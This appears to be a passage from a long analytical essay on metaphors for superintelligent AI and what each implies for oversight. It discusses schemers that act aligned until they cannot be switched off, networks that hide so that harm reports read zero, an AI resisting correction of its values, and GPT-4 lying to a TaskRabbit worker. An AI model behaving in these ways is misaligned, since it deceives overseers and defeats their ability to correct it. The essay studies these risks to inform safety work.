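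Hinton's standard for AI is that it care more about each of us than about itself. Natural selection didn't make mothers care that much about each baby, and no single baby controls its mother. An AI would have no genetic reason to ration its care, but it would have to divide that care among eight billion people. If it cared about humanity as a whole, it might sacrifice some of us for the rest, as a bird short of food may let its smallest chick starve.

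Species also differ in which young mothers care for. Maternal rats are attracted to pups in general, while a ewe bonds with a particular lamb. An AI with a ewe's instinct might be devoted to its own users, or to the country that built it, and indifferent to everyone else.

### A network that brings water

When Hinton first made the proposal, he said he didn't know how to implement it technically, according to *Entrepreneur*. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) had already suggested training systems to have kindness as a basic motivation, alongside their other learned goals. But a system can't be kind to someone without working out what that person thinks and wants, which the paper treats as largely unsolved.

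Balogh (2026) built a small working version of Hinton's proposal in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. He argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, because someone must first teach it to care. In his simulated world, a few people get thirsty and ask for water. A "child" network can bring them water or carry on with its own rewarded task. The water is sometimes poisoned, and the network can replace it if it allows enough time. A "mother" network supervises the child and then leaves.

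Balogh proves that if neither a learner's goal nor its inputs depend on what happens to other people, it will learn the same behaviour whichever outcomes we label as harmful, so care for those people has to come from outside the learner.

Learning which actions are harmful wasn't enough to prevent harm either. Balogh's networks learned to rate how acceptable each action was for the people affected. In one test, three of five networks still sometimes poisoned people even though their ratings were correct. None did when a veto blocked actions rated unacceptable whenever a better one was available, although one of the five still often failed to bring water in time.

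A penalty for harm is less dependable than a veto, because a large enough reward for the network's own task can outweigh it. The mother is at risk in the same way if the child can switch her off. By Balogh's formula, with his settings, the child does better without her whenever the reward for helping someone is less than about 82% of the reward for a step of its own task.

The guarantees hold only for the 27 kinds of situation that Balogh listed in advance. When two people ask for water at once, or the water can run out, the original list can wrongly indicate that the network has time to spare. Shortages shared by several dependants also cause the conflict Trivers described, and any AI that looked after all of humanity would face them constantly.

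It's doubtful that the veto amounts to a maternal instinct, because the network may still prefer its own task and the veto only stops it from acting on that preference. Hinton claims that an AI mother could remove her instinct but wouldn't want to, because she wouldn't want us to die. Balogh has no general result on whether his network would choose to keep the veto, and his guarantees assume that the network can't tamper with it.

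Hinton argues that an AI that cares about us has a reason not to change, because it can see that it would protect us less well if it stopped caring. His reasoning is good, but it also has the unwanted consequence that an AI whose care is slightly wrong has the same reason to keep it that way and to stop us from correcting it.

### Guardrails, feelings and mothers

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Hinton made the proposal, wants developers to hard-wire guardrails into AI, including "submission to humans" and "empathy", according to illuminem. Such systems, which he calls objective-driven AI, would act only to complete the objectives we give them, within the guardrails. Balogh's veto is arguably closer to LeCun's guardrails than to anything maternal.

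LeCun's two guardrails can conflict. If someone orders an AI to help with something that will ruin their life, submission requires it to help, but empathy would lead it to refuse. Hinton thinks submission won't last once machines are smarter than us, so he would rely on empathy. If he is right about submission, LeCun needs a guardrail that a superintelligence can't get around, and nobody yet knows how to hard-wire one into a system that learns most of its behavior from data.

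The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate caring, so he would rely on regulation instead. Harry Haladjian and Carlos Montemayor agree that AI can't have emotional intelligence, but in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* they argue that the problem is not only what computers are made of but also that simulated emotion is strategic.

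Hinton disagrees about what machines can feel. TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) announced that he would argue there is no reason why AIs can't have subjective experiences. But an AI could have experiences without caring about us, and safety depends on what it does when caring requires sacrifice. A nurse can look after patients well without loving them, and some parents neglect children they love. Thagard's objection is strongest as a point about reliability. A mother's body helps keep her caring at three in the morning, and an AI doesn't gain an equivalent just by learning to talk like a mother.

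The two men disagree less about policy. Hinton told the Canadian senators that companies should have to test chatbots thoroughly before release and publish the results. He also wants much more research on how to live with a superintelligence, and guessed that at most 1% of AI researchers work on this.

Boran calls the proposal sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but Hinton could drop the word "maternal" without giving up any of his premises, since fathers raise babies too. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* makes a related but more damaging criticism by questioning whether a maternal instinct exists at all. If good parenting depends heavily on practice, sleep and help from other people, developers have no ready-made instinct to copy, and an AI parent might need some equivalent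 of these.

### The eight-year-old heir

Hinton's baby doesn't choose its mother, and natural selection has usually made her fit to care for it before it is born. The orphaned heir in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) has to hire someone, and the applicants fall into three types. Saints sincerely want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants want to please the child now, or to follow instructions to the letter, whatever happens later. Schemers want the company's money and power for their own purposes.

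The child can think of three tests, but both of the wrong types can pass them all.

| The child's test | How a sycophant passes | How a schemer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Explain your plans for the company | offers a bad plan that sounds good to an eight-year-old | says whatever will get the job |
| Decide things as the child would | really does, and would ruin the company | imitates the child until hired |
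| Run everything for a trial period | keeps the child happy and the bank balance high | behaves well until the job is secure |

A saint might even do worse than a sycophant, for example by insisting on a dentist's appointment.

The child's tests correspond to the rewards people give a model for good behaviour. A sycophantic AI financial adviser might put its clients' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look very good for a while. Cotra warns that such models could learn to tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to check on them.

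Balogh built a small example of this. He gave his networks a new action, hiding, which earned a high reward and made every report favorable. A network that had learned from reports hid on almost every step. It caused 22 times the unavoidable amount of harm, while the reported harm was zero. A network that learned from what actually happened to people did no avoidable harm. The heir has to rely on reports, because a child can see the bank balance but can't judge whether the company is sound.

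Cotra's example of a schemer is a model that designs drugs. Early in training, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model comes to want that knowledge for its own sake. Later it works out that it is in training and that its developers wanted something else. It then behaves as a saint would so that they won't change it. Once nobody can switch it off, it starts building particle colliders to learn more physics.

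The drug designer analogy is more useful here than the heir analogy because it explains where the bad motive comes from. Human schemers, like the chimpanzee, arrive with their motives, and many apply because the child is rich. We therefore can't use the hiring story to estimate how many schemers training would produce. Cotra reports that optimists think training will find saints fairly easily, while pessimists think it will find schemers more easily.

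Developers also have options that the child lacks. They can test weaker models first, inspect their internals, and reward models for reporting each other's misconduct. Pessimists, though, expect scheming models to cooperate rather than report each other once they are together stronger than us.

Cotra's story still exposes a gap in Hinton's plan, because an AI with other goals would have every reason to act like a devoted mother while we were deciding whether to trust it. Hinton therefore needs a way to tell whether an AI cares about us, as well as a way to make it care. Even for today's models, it is uncertain whether values taught in training carry over to new situations.

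### Children who never grow up

If a superintelligence were our parent, our safety would depend on how much it cared about us and how well it understood what is good for us. We could advise it and complain to it, but we couldn't overrule it, so both its care and its understanding would have to be right before it took charge.

Even then, it might be overprotective. One of Hinton's slides in Toronto described AI mothers as wanting humans to be happy and to realise "their full but rather limited potential". Such an AI might take away motorcycles, whisky and eventually elections, and it might be right each time that we would be safer without them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagrees with Hinton's proposal and calls for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection applies even if the AI mother works as he hopes.

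Parents may overrule a small child partly because the child can't yet judge for itself, and they are supposed to prepare it to do so. In Hinton's picture, humans never become able to judge for themselves, and the gap between them and the AI might keep widening. A child with bad parents can also turn to a teacher or a court, but humans might have no authority above a superintelligence to turn to.

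A good parent lets children climb trees, and an AI might value our freedom in the same way. But it would decide which trees. (Whether we ought to accept the judgement of a wiser being is a question that people more often raise about gods.)

We could equally well compare humanity to an old woman whose son looks after her. He may be far more capable than she is by now, but unlike a child, she is an adult with rights. While her mind was clear, she could write down how she wanted to live and which decisions he must leave to her. While humans are still more powerful than AI, they could likewise settle which decisions will remain theirs. Courts can hold the son to his mother's document, but as with the aliens, we would need some other reason to expect a superintelligence to keep to the terms.

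## AI as a god

People who call a superintelligence a god may be granting it much more than power over us, since many believers hold that God can't be wrong. They may mean that it could do anything, that it would know far more than we do, or that we ought to obey or worship it.

Great power doesn't imply knowledge, since a hurricane has enormous power and knows nothing. (Unlimited power might bring knowledge with it, but no AI could have unlimited power.) Knowledge doesn't imply good moral judgment either. A poisoner may know more about arsenic than anyone else in the county and still be a bad judge of when to use it. Nor does moral authority call for worship, since you can take a wise friend's moral advice for decades without worshipping her. People can also worship a god without treating him as a moral authority. The ancient Greeks sacrificed to Zeus, who in their stories overthrew his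 father and deceived his wife, but few of them took his marriage as a model.

### Warnings, churches and idols

*We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) used "God-like" as a warning. Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, thought that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) didn't convey the enormity of what companies were trying to build. He defined God-like AI as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He wrote that a few companies were racing towards it with no oversight, while alignment remained "essentially an unsolved research problem". Two months later the British government chose him to chair its new AI taskforce.

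Hogarth describes a god with power and knowledge, but he doesn't suggest that anyone should obey it. The research institute founded by computer scientist Timnit Gebru dismissed existentially dangerous God-like AI as hype that companies use to attract attention and money. Gebru also advised, "Don't attempt to build a God", and Hogarth noticed that many alignment researchers say much the same. Her advice is consistent with the institute's view, because a company that tries to build a god and fails can still do a lot of damage.

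Anthony Levandowski, who co-founded Google's self-driving car programme, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. Its purpose was to promote "the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society by worshipping it, according to *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* (Valentino, 2024). Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, quotes a 2017 interview in which Levandowski said that the AI would "effectively be a god", though "not a god in the sense that it makes lightning or causes hurricanes". He asked what else people would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human.

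Levandowski drops the claim about power and bases his case for an AI god on intelligence alone, which leaves him without an argument for worship. He did hint that people who opposed his church might end up as livestock rather than pets once machines took over. That would be a reason to be polite to the machines, but it doesn't show that they would deserve worship.

Levandowski's church stayed small. He closed it, gave its $175,172 to a civil rights fund, and relaunched it in late 2023, claiming a couple of thousand members. Valentino looked for them and found a Reddit group with 342 members.

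In *Anden i maskinen* (Fokus, 2026), Daniel Alm names two newer movements that worship AI, Theta Noir and the Church of Molt. He sees the attraction of AI worship in Levandowski's promise that "This time you will be able to talk to God, literally". An AI god answers at once, so its followers need less faith.

The same feature worries the Catholic Church. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note that Pope Francis approved, condemns substituting a human artefact for God as idolatry. According to the note, AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but do not speak, because it speaks or at least seems to. The note describes AI as "a pale reflection of humanity", so people who worship it are really worshipping humanity and becoming slaves to their own work.

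Some of this argument depends on AI's present defects. The note points out that AI is fallible, and quotes the Book of Wisdom on idols, which are worse than the man who made them because he is alive and they are not. A superintelligence might make far fewer mistakes than its makers, and people might come to disagree about whether it was alive. The objection that it is an artefact would still stand. This objection has force even for readers who don't share the faith, because an AI's commandments would depend on what its developers had trained it to say. Its worshippers would in effect be obeying a company, which could quickly change those commandments.

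In October 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said it was "a real safety issue" when people ascribe "religious force or a surrender of human judgment" to AI models. *OpenAI's Altman* (Berkowitz, 2026) interpreted this as a dig at Anthropic, whose co-founder Christopher Olah had been meeting religious leaders to discuss whether models are conscious and how to give them morals. But asking religious leaders how a model should behave is nearly the opposite of surrendering to the model's judgment. Altman's warning applies better to someone who asks a chatbot what is right and accepts the answer without question.

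### The summoned demon

The malign version of the metaphor comes from Elon Musk. He warned at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). He reminded the audience of stories about a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon, and added, "Doesn't work out" (CSER, *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*). Musk wanted regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level, and he helped to found OpenAI the next year.

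Musk's argument is about controllability, and the pentagram and holy water stand for safety measures. One obvious weakness is that storytellers choose their endings, and a story in which the pentagram holds would end quickly. In some legends the restraints do hold for a while. King Solomon gets demons to help him build the Temple, and in the Talmud's version he keeps their king, Ashmedai, on a chain. Then Solomon asks what makes demons superior to humans. Ashmedai offers to show him if Solomon takes off the chain and hands over his magic ring. Solomon does, and Ashmedai hurls him hundreds of miles away.

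Neither story is evidence about AI, but the failure in the Talmud's is more instructive. The chain held, and the demon got free by persuading the one person who could remove it. Developers who rely on containing a superintelligence would have to worry about it persuading their own staff as well as about flaws in the container.

Like the chimpanzee, the demon also arrives with its motives already formed, which an AI does not. Musk's argument doesn't depend on the demon being wicked, though, and by 2018 he was using the anthill metaphor instead.

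### Why no AI would be omnipotent

Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, compares the traditional attributes of God with those of a superintelligence and concludes that a superintelligence couldn't have unlimited power. People might think it did, because its abilities would be so broad. Uyar points out that nobody checks a calculator's multiplication, even if the calculator cost a dollar. That trust is sensible, but only because we have other ways to work out the answer and calculators keep getting it right.

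Physics would limit what a superintelligence could do. It couldn't create energy, and it couldn't send a signal faster than light, so an order to a machine on Mars would take at least three minutes to arrive, and sometimes more than twenty. Mathematics would limit it too. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. His proof applies to a superintelligence running on a computer, because that is also a program.

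The need for data is probably more important in practice. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If a superintelligence measured today's weather a thousand times more precisely than we do, its errors would take ten more doublings to become as large as ours, since 2<sup>10</sup> is about 1,000, so it would gain only 20 days of useful forecast. And if nobody knows what a new drug does to the liver over ten years, a superintelligence might design a much better trial or simulation, but it would still need measurements, and some measurements take time.

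Even if a superintelligence were fallible, we might not be able to defeat it. After losing to DeepMind's Go program in 2017, the world champion Ke Jie said it had become "like a god of Go". But in 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat KataGo, another superhuman program, in 14 games out of 15. He exploited a weakness that researchers had found by training a second program to play against KataGo repeatedly. We couldn't count on a superintelligence to let us practise against it like that.

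The limits on an AI's power matter more because they show that it would depend on chips, electricity, laboratories and data. People who control these can slow the AI down or stop it for as long as they keep control. A god has no such dependencies, so talk of omnipotence makes these options easy to overlook.

### Oracle, genie and sovereign

Humans decide how much power to give an AI, at least at first, whereas believers don't usually think that they gave God his power. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of system that differ in how much power humans give them.

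| | What the AI does | What humans still decide | What alignment has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | answers questions | what to ask, and whether to act on the answer | honest answers, with no attempt to steer people or events |
| Genie | carries out a command, then waits for another | each command | acting on what people meant, including what they forgot to mention, and stopping when told |
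| Sovereign | pursues broad, long-term aims without waiting for orders | the aims, before it starts | aims that stay good in situations nobody foresaw |

An oracle looks the safest because it only talks. We could keep it off the internet and check whether several oracles give the same answer to a question. But talk can persuade people to act. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, testers had the model ask a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. As Hogarth tells it, the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. An oracle with goals of its own could likewise use its answers to get people to do what it can't.

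Hogarth illustrates the genie with an example from Stuart Russell. The United Nations asks an AI to make the oceans less acidic and, knowing that careless wishes are dangerous, requires the by-products to be non-toxic and harmless to fish. But nobody specifies that the air must stay breathable. The AI invents a catalyst that meets every condition but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates.

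Bostrom suggested that a genie could describe the likely results of a command and ask for confirmation before carrying it out. This preview would have saved the people in Russell's example if the genie had mentioned the oxygen, so it works only if the genie is already a good oracle. Bostrom also noted that a preview could be added to a sovereign. If a genie can reliably fill in everything we forgot to say, it must understand what we want and act on it, which is most of what a good sovereign needs. Building a genie instead of a sovereign therefore simplifies alignment less than one might hope.

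Oracles and genies are also risky even without misalignment, because they serve whoever owns them. A perfectly obedient genie would be disastrous if a tyrant owned it. A sovereign with good aims could refuse a tyrant's orders, but it could also refuse anyone else's.

The boundaries between the three depend partly on how people behave. If a government does whatever its oracle recommends and officials stop asking why, the oracle governs the country even though it only answers questions.

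### Is it right because the AI says so?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, a man is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer. He is certain that piety requires this, and cites how Zeus treated his own father. Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. When a superintelligence gives moral advice, we can similarly ask whether an act is right because the AI endorses it, or whether the AI endorses it because it is right.

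Uyar imagines a superintelligence that has ended a third world war and prevented a dozen others, so nobody questions its ethics anymore. It then lists 100 people to kill tomorrow for the good of future generations.

If acts are right because the AI endorses them, killing these people is right and there is nothing to check. Killing them would have been wrong, though, if retraining had led the AI to oppose it. And if another company's superintelligence forbade the killings, they would be both right and wrong. Some theists accept the same view about God but avoid the arbitrariness by adding that God is good by nature, so he couldn't command cruelty. Developers can't say this about an AI, because they could have trained it to have a different character.

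If the AI endorses acts because they are right, then what is right doesn't depend on the AI, and the AI can be wrong about it. That makes it more like an expert witness than a god. Deferring to an expert can be reasonable, and a superintelligence might know far more about ethics than we do. But we trust doctors partly because we can see whether their patients recover, and there is no such test for moral advice. In Uyar's story, we can see from the AI's record that it is very good at stopping wars, but not whether it gives 100 lives the weight they deserve.

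We should check the AI's advice against cases where we are confident of the answer, but we need advice most where we are unsure or mistaken. Suppose the AI agrees with us about 99 cases and shocks us on the hundredth. It may have seen something we missed, or its values may differ from good ones in this kind of case. Its agreement on the other 99 fits both explanations. Uyar observes that believers often accept disasters as part of a greater good that God understands and they don't, and a misaligned AI could justify harm in the same way.

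Still, much moral advice contains factual claims that we can check separately. In another of Uyar's scenarios, a superintelligence managing the world's health care during a pandemic calculates that sacrificing a small part of the population would save millions. Other systems and human epidemiologists can check whether the sacrifice would save that many people and whether something less terrible would work. But the superintelligence's skill with viruses gives it no authority on whether it is permissible to kill some people to save more.

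The AI could offer us an argument for acting a certain way. If the argument is sound, it gives us a reason to act regardless of who thought of it. But a superintelligence could probably make a bad argument sound convincing, so we would also want it, or a rival system, to argue the other side as hard as it can. If both sides convince us, our being convinced is weak evidence that either argument is sound.

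People might also give an AI the kind of authority that a supreme court has. A court's ruling is binding even when it is mistaken, because disputes need a final decision, so people can accept the court's authority without thinking it infallible. But there must be some way to correct the court later, by a new ruling or a constitutional amendment, so an AI judge would be tolerable only while humans could still overrule or replace it.

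### Could a superintelligence matter more than we do?

Moral standing is different from moral authority. A cow probably has moral standing, but people don't defer to its judgement. Someone could likewise believe that an AI model suffers and still refuse to take orders from it. When the Google DeepMind scientist Jon Barron complained in 2026 that colleagues were trying to "elevate the moral standing" of AI models, his concern was therefore different from Altman's worry about the surrender of judgement.

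Some philosophers think an AI's claims on us could be stronger than a human's. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, describes two ways this could happen. A "super-beneficiary" would get much more well-being than a human out of the same resources, for example because it ran faster or felt pleasure more intensely. A "super-patient" would have higher moral standing, so its interests would count for more than equally strong human interests.

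The usual reply is that all beings above some threshold have equal moral standing. A being reaches the threshold by having a certain capacity, such as the ability to act for moral reasons, and having more of it makes no further difference. We already think that a brilliant surgeon has no greater right to life than a man who can barely read. John Rawls compared this kind of equality to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre.

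Critics of the threshold view can ask why differences in capacity should matter a great deal between a mouse and a human, but stop mattering at the point where humans rank highest. Defenders can answer that nobody has described what a higher standing would consist of. That is a fair answer, but mice couldn't describe our standing either. The threshold view seems more plausible to me than the view that standing keeps rising with capacity without limit, though the case for it is far from conclusive.

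Even if the threshold view is right, it deals only with super-patients. Suppose we have one dose of a painkiller, which would spare either a human or a digital mind an hour of agony. If the digital mind runs a thousand times as fast as a human brain, that hour will feel to it like a thousand hours. We can give the two equal standing and still conclude that the digital mind should get the dose. Equal standing may protect us from being killed for the benefit of such minds, but we could still lose our share of scarce resources to them.

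Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could serve both humans and digital minds well. If digital minds got 99.99% of all resources and humans got 0.01%, someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would lose almost nothing. If digital minds also made the economy a million times larger, the humans' share would be 100 times the size of today's whole economy. But humans would still depend on the digital minds to keep the agreement.

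Intelligence plays only a small part in how much a mind can benefit from something. A superintelligence that felt nothing would get no benefit from a painkiller, and a digital mind could be a super-beneficiary without being more intelligent than humans.

### Before there is a god

Like the ant metaphor, the god metaphor implies that people could not correct a superintelligence after creating it, so they must either get its goals right beforehand or not create it. Hogarth wants to slow development until people know how to make superintelligence safe, and Gebru wants developers to build systems with well-defined jobs instead. Levandowski accepts the loss of control and hopes to be on good terms with the superintelligence.

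Developers can't avoid the alignment problem by building a superintelligence first and asking it what is right. The Euthyphro question asks whether things are right because a god says so, or whether the god says so because they are right. If an AI's word makes things right, its makers settled all of ethics by accident when they trained it. If it doesn't, they need an AI that honestly tries to find out what is right, and some way to tell that they have one. They would have to solve that alignment problem before following the AI's advice.

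If a system is less powerful than a god, people have options between aligning it perfectly and not building it. They can review an oracle's answers, give a genie small tasks before large ones, and decide not to build a sovereign. These precautions work only while humans can still refuse to hand over more power, and refusing may be hard for a company that is losing a race to its competitors.

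## The same decision under each metaphor

People who use the five metaphors usually make these assumptions, and recommend safety work to match.

| Metaphor | Source of the AI's goals | Can humans control it? | Who has moral standing? | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans as ants | something unrelated to us | no | humans, but the AI may ignore it | get its goals right before it is powerful, or don't build it |
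| AI as alien | a history unlike ours | only until it is stronger | humans, and possibly the AI | examine its internals, test for hidden goals, agree terms early |
| AI as child | largely its upbringing | yes at first, then less | both, and its makers owe it care | teach good character, loosen control in stages |
| AI as parent | built-in concern for us | no, but we can influence it | humans, and possibly the AI | make it care, and check that the care is real |
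| AI as god | its own nature | no | both, and perhaps the AI more | limit its powers, or don't build it |

### An AI asks to work without approval

Suppose an AI proposes changes to the software that runs a country's electricity grid, and engineers approve each change before it takes effect. The AI is better at this work than they are. In two years it has made 40,000 proposals. The engineers rejected a few hundred as mistakes but saw no sign of dishonesty, and nothing they approved did serious harm. The AI now asks to make changes without their approval.

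The AI's record is good evidence about ordinary mistakes but poor evidence about disasters. If ending approval would save $10 million a year, and the worst disaster the AI could cause on the grid would cost $100 billion, then ending approval is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of that disaster each year. But an AI with a 1 in 10 chance of causing the disaster each year would still have an 81% chance of going two years without one. The engineers also checked its work throughout, so the record doesn't show what it would do unchecked. They have to make up for the missing evidence with assumptions about what kind of thing the AI is.

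Someone who thinks we are ants to the AI would refuse the request. If the AI's goals have nothing to do with our welfare, the engineers' approval is all that protects their customers. The request doesn't fit the metaphor well, though, because people don't ask ants for permission. If the AI has to ask, the engineers can probably still stop it. The case for refusing would be weaker if there were evidence that the AI would give up something it wanted in order to keep people's heating on.

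Someone who thinks of the AI as an alien would refuse for now and start negotiating, because good behaviour reveals little about a strange mind's motives. The engineers might offer it control of routine repairs in exchange for helping researchers examine how it makes decisions. They could give it more control if the researchers found no hidden aims, or if there were some way to enforce a bargain with it.

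In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) calls the arrival of superior aliens an almost perfect analogue of that of a sentient superintelligence, and expects the AI to judge us partly by our conduct, which would give the engineers a reason to keep their promises. Van Belle also suggests that an AI might treat us well in the hope that its own, more powerful successors will treat it well. This gives the AI a reason to be kind only if those successors would know how it had behaved and would care. Van Belle has no empirical evidence for the suggestion.

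If the AI is more like a child, the engineers should grant part of the request. This assumes that training gave the AI a good character that it will keep when nobody is checking. The AI could restart failed servers by itself this year and reroute power next year, while the engineers kept approving anything that could black out a city. They should give it less freedom if its developer replaced the model six months ago, because most of the record would then belong to a different AI. They should also withhold any freedom they couldn't later take back.

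The parent metaphor gives the strongest case for saying yes. A mother doesn't need her three-year-old's approval to give the child medicine. If the AI cares about the customers and understands the grid better than the engineers do, waiting for approval only delays its help. If it is only pretending to care, the metaphor favors saying no. A caring guardian would also understand why people who can't tell good guardians from bad ones want to keep a veto, so if the AI pressed for an immediate answer, that would count against it. Patience would be weaker evidence in its favor, because an AI that was pretending to care could also wait.

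People who call the AI a god would disagree about the request. A worshipper would grant it, because a wiser being shouldn't need permission from a less wise one. Someone who uses the word as a warning, as Ian Hogarth does, would refuse, because it might be impossible to take the power back. The AI now works like Bostrom's genie with a preview, and it is asking to become something closer to a sovereign.

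Refusing the AI's request makes a difference only if the engineers' approval is a real check. If all the rejected proposals date from the first year, the AI may have improved since then, or the engineers may have stopped reading carefully, in which case the AI already has most of what it is asking for.

### Why the same record leads to opposite advice

Suppose the AI once reported a mistake it had made that nobody else had noticed. Someone who thinks of it as a child will see honesty and a reason to trust it with more, but someone who thinks of it as an alien will point out that the admission did it little harm and made the engineers trust it, which is what a patient strategist would want.

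More admissions of the same kind won't settle the disagreement, because both people expect them. They disagree about what the AI would do if admitting a mistake had bad consequences and it thought nobody would otherwise find out. The engineers could use a faulty reading to lead it into such a mistake, and see whether it admits it after noticing.

This disagreement is about how the AI's goals form. If training shapes what the AI wants, its upbringing is a reason to trust it. But training may shape only what it does while someone is checking, in which case the engineers learn little from watching it behave well.

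The advice also depends on whether the two sides can communicate and keep agreements. Communication is easy here, because the AI has just made its request in plain language, but keeping agreements is harder. The engineers can respond to a breach only while they can still disconnect the AI, and the AI can rely on their promises only if next year's managers will honour them.

How fast the AI pulls ahead also matters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts into three groups. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate everyone else, and the second expects superintelligence to escape control and kill or disempower humanity. Both expect rapid progress and differ mainly over whether anyone could control the result. The third group expects slower progress, in which AI takes over many jobs but civilisation stays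 recognisable.

Amadori and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete on their own was doubling every seven months. At that rate, an AI that its developer kept upgrading would be able to handle tasks about eleven times as long by the end of the two years. Much of its record would come from a weaker system, so a freedom that was safe to grant in January might be unsafe by December.

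Finally, it matters whether either side depends on the other. The AI depends on human infrastructure and data, which *The Mirror and the Black Box* (Mishra and Henriksen, 2026) lists among the things godlike metaphors hide. But the grid may also come to depend on the AI. If the engineers grant the AI freedom in stages, as a parent would, and then forget how to run the grid themselves, they can't withdraw that freedom without risking blackouts.

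### What all five leave out

Each metaphor has only two parties, a single superintelligence and humanity as a whole. But a company trained the grid's AI and sells it, and may want the engineers to say yes because a product that needs less supervision is easier to sell. The company could even train the AI to make the request. The engineers should therefore find out where the request came from, although parents rarely have to do this when a teenager asks for the car keys.

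There may not be a single AI either. Van Belle thinks it is too early to tell whether there will be one superintelligence, many similar ones or a large ecosystem of different ones. Google (2026) announced in May that AI agents had built a working operating system. According to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, a few dozen agents worked on it, and one was assigned to detect and prevent cheating. If a team like this ran the grid, it would be unclear whose good conduct the record described.

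If a thousand grids used copies of the same AI, they might all fail in the same way on the same day. But the engineers, unlike parents, can put one copy in a simulated grid and watch what it does when it can act without approval, though it may detect that the grid isn't real.

Competitors and laws could also decide the matter. If a neighbouring country lets its AI act alone and gets cheaper electricity, the engineers will find it harder to refuse. But a regulator could require a named engineer to sign any change that might cut off a hospital, however well the AI has behaved.

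### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate species. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, and that people can and should keep control of it. They think the important property is power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People can make an AI very capable without giving it much power.

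Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not defend the engineers' current arrangement. They consider human approval of every action an extreme form of oversight, which usually turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to something less safe. They list many alternatives, including audits, monitoring, permissions limited to what each job requires, reversible changes and circuit breakers that stop the AI automatically. With these, the engineers could stop approving each change without letting the AI act unchecked. These measures are more practical than anything the five metaphors suggest, partly because the engineers don't first have to decide what the AI is.

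Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test a system in less critical settings before trusting it with important decisions. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with a power station.

A good record should show reliability as well as accuracy. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors want developers to measure the two separately, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). For example, an AI that is right 99% of the time might fail at random, or it might fail whenever there is a thunderstorm. If it fails in thunderstorms, the engineers can go back to approving changes in bad weather.

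Such testing catches incompetent systems more easily than deceptive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine a system's internals and use other AIs to help detect it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would hold against something far more capable. It compares the controls to a good password, which will probably keep out an ordinary criminal but not the Mossad. It also predicts that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, so the careful testing Narayanan and Kapoor describe may not happen.

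The two sides also disagree about whether an AI could be much more capable than its overseers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. The forecasters see no reason why AI's limit should be the human level. If the engineers keep up by using AI tools, they will need some reason to trust those tools too.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main policy recommendation is resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that safety doesn't depend on a single chokepoint. In May 2026, they argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that governments should invest in resilience before resorting to extraordinary restrictions on AI companies. For the grid, resilience could mean that the engineers practise running it without the AI for a week every spring, so that they can withdraw the AI's freedom if they have to.

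### AI as a social technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which organise information that people have produced. In this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through a machine. On this view, we should ask which people would gain power if the engineers stopped approving changes, and it is a mistake to treat the AI's request as coming from someone who wants to be free.

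Suppose an electricity shortage means that either a suburb or an aluminium smelter has to be cut off. Skill at running a grid doesn't settle which it should be. *AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) similarly argues that government officials constantly have to choose between goals that have no common measure, and that optimisation provides no objective way to weigh them.

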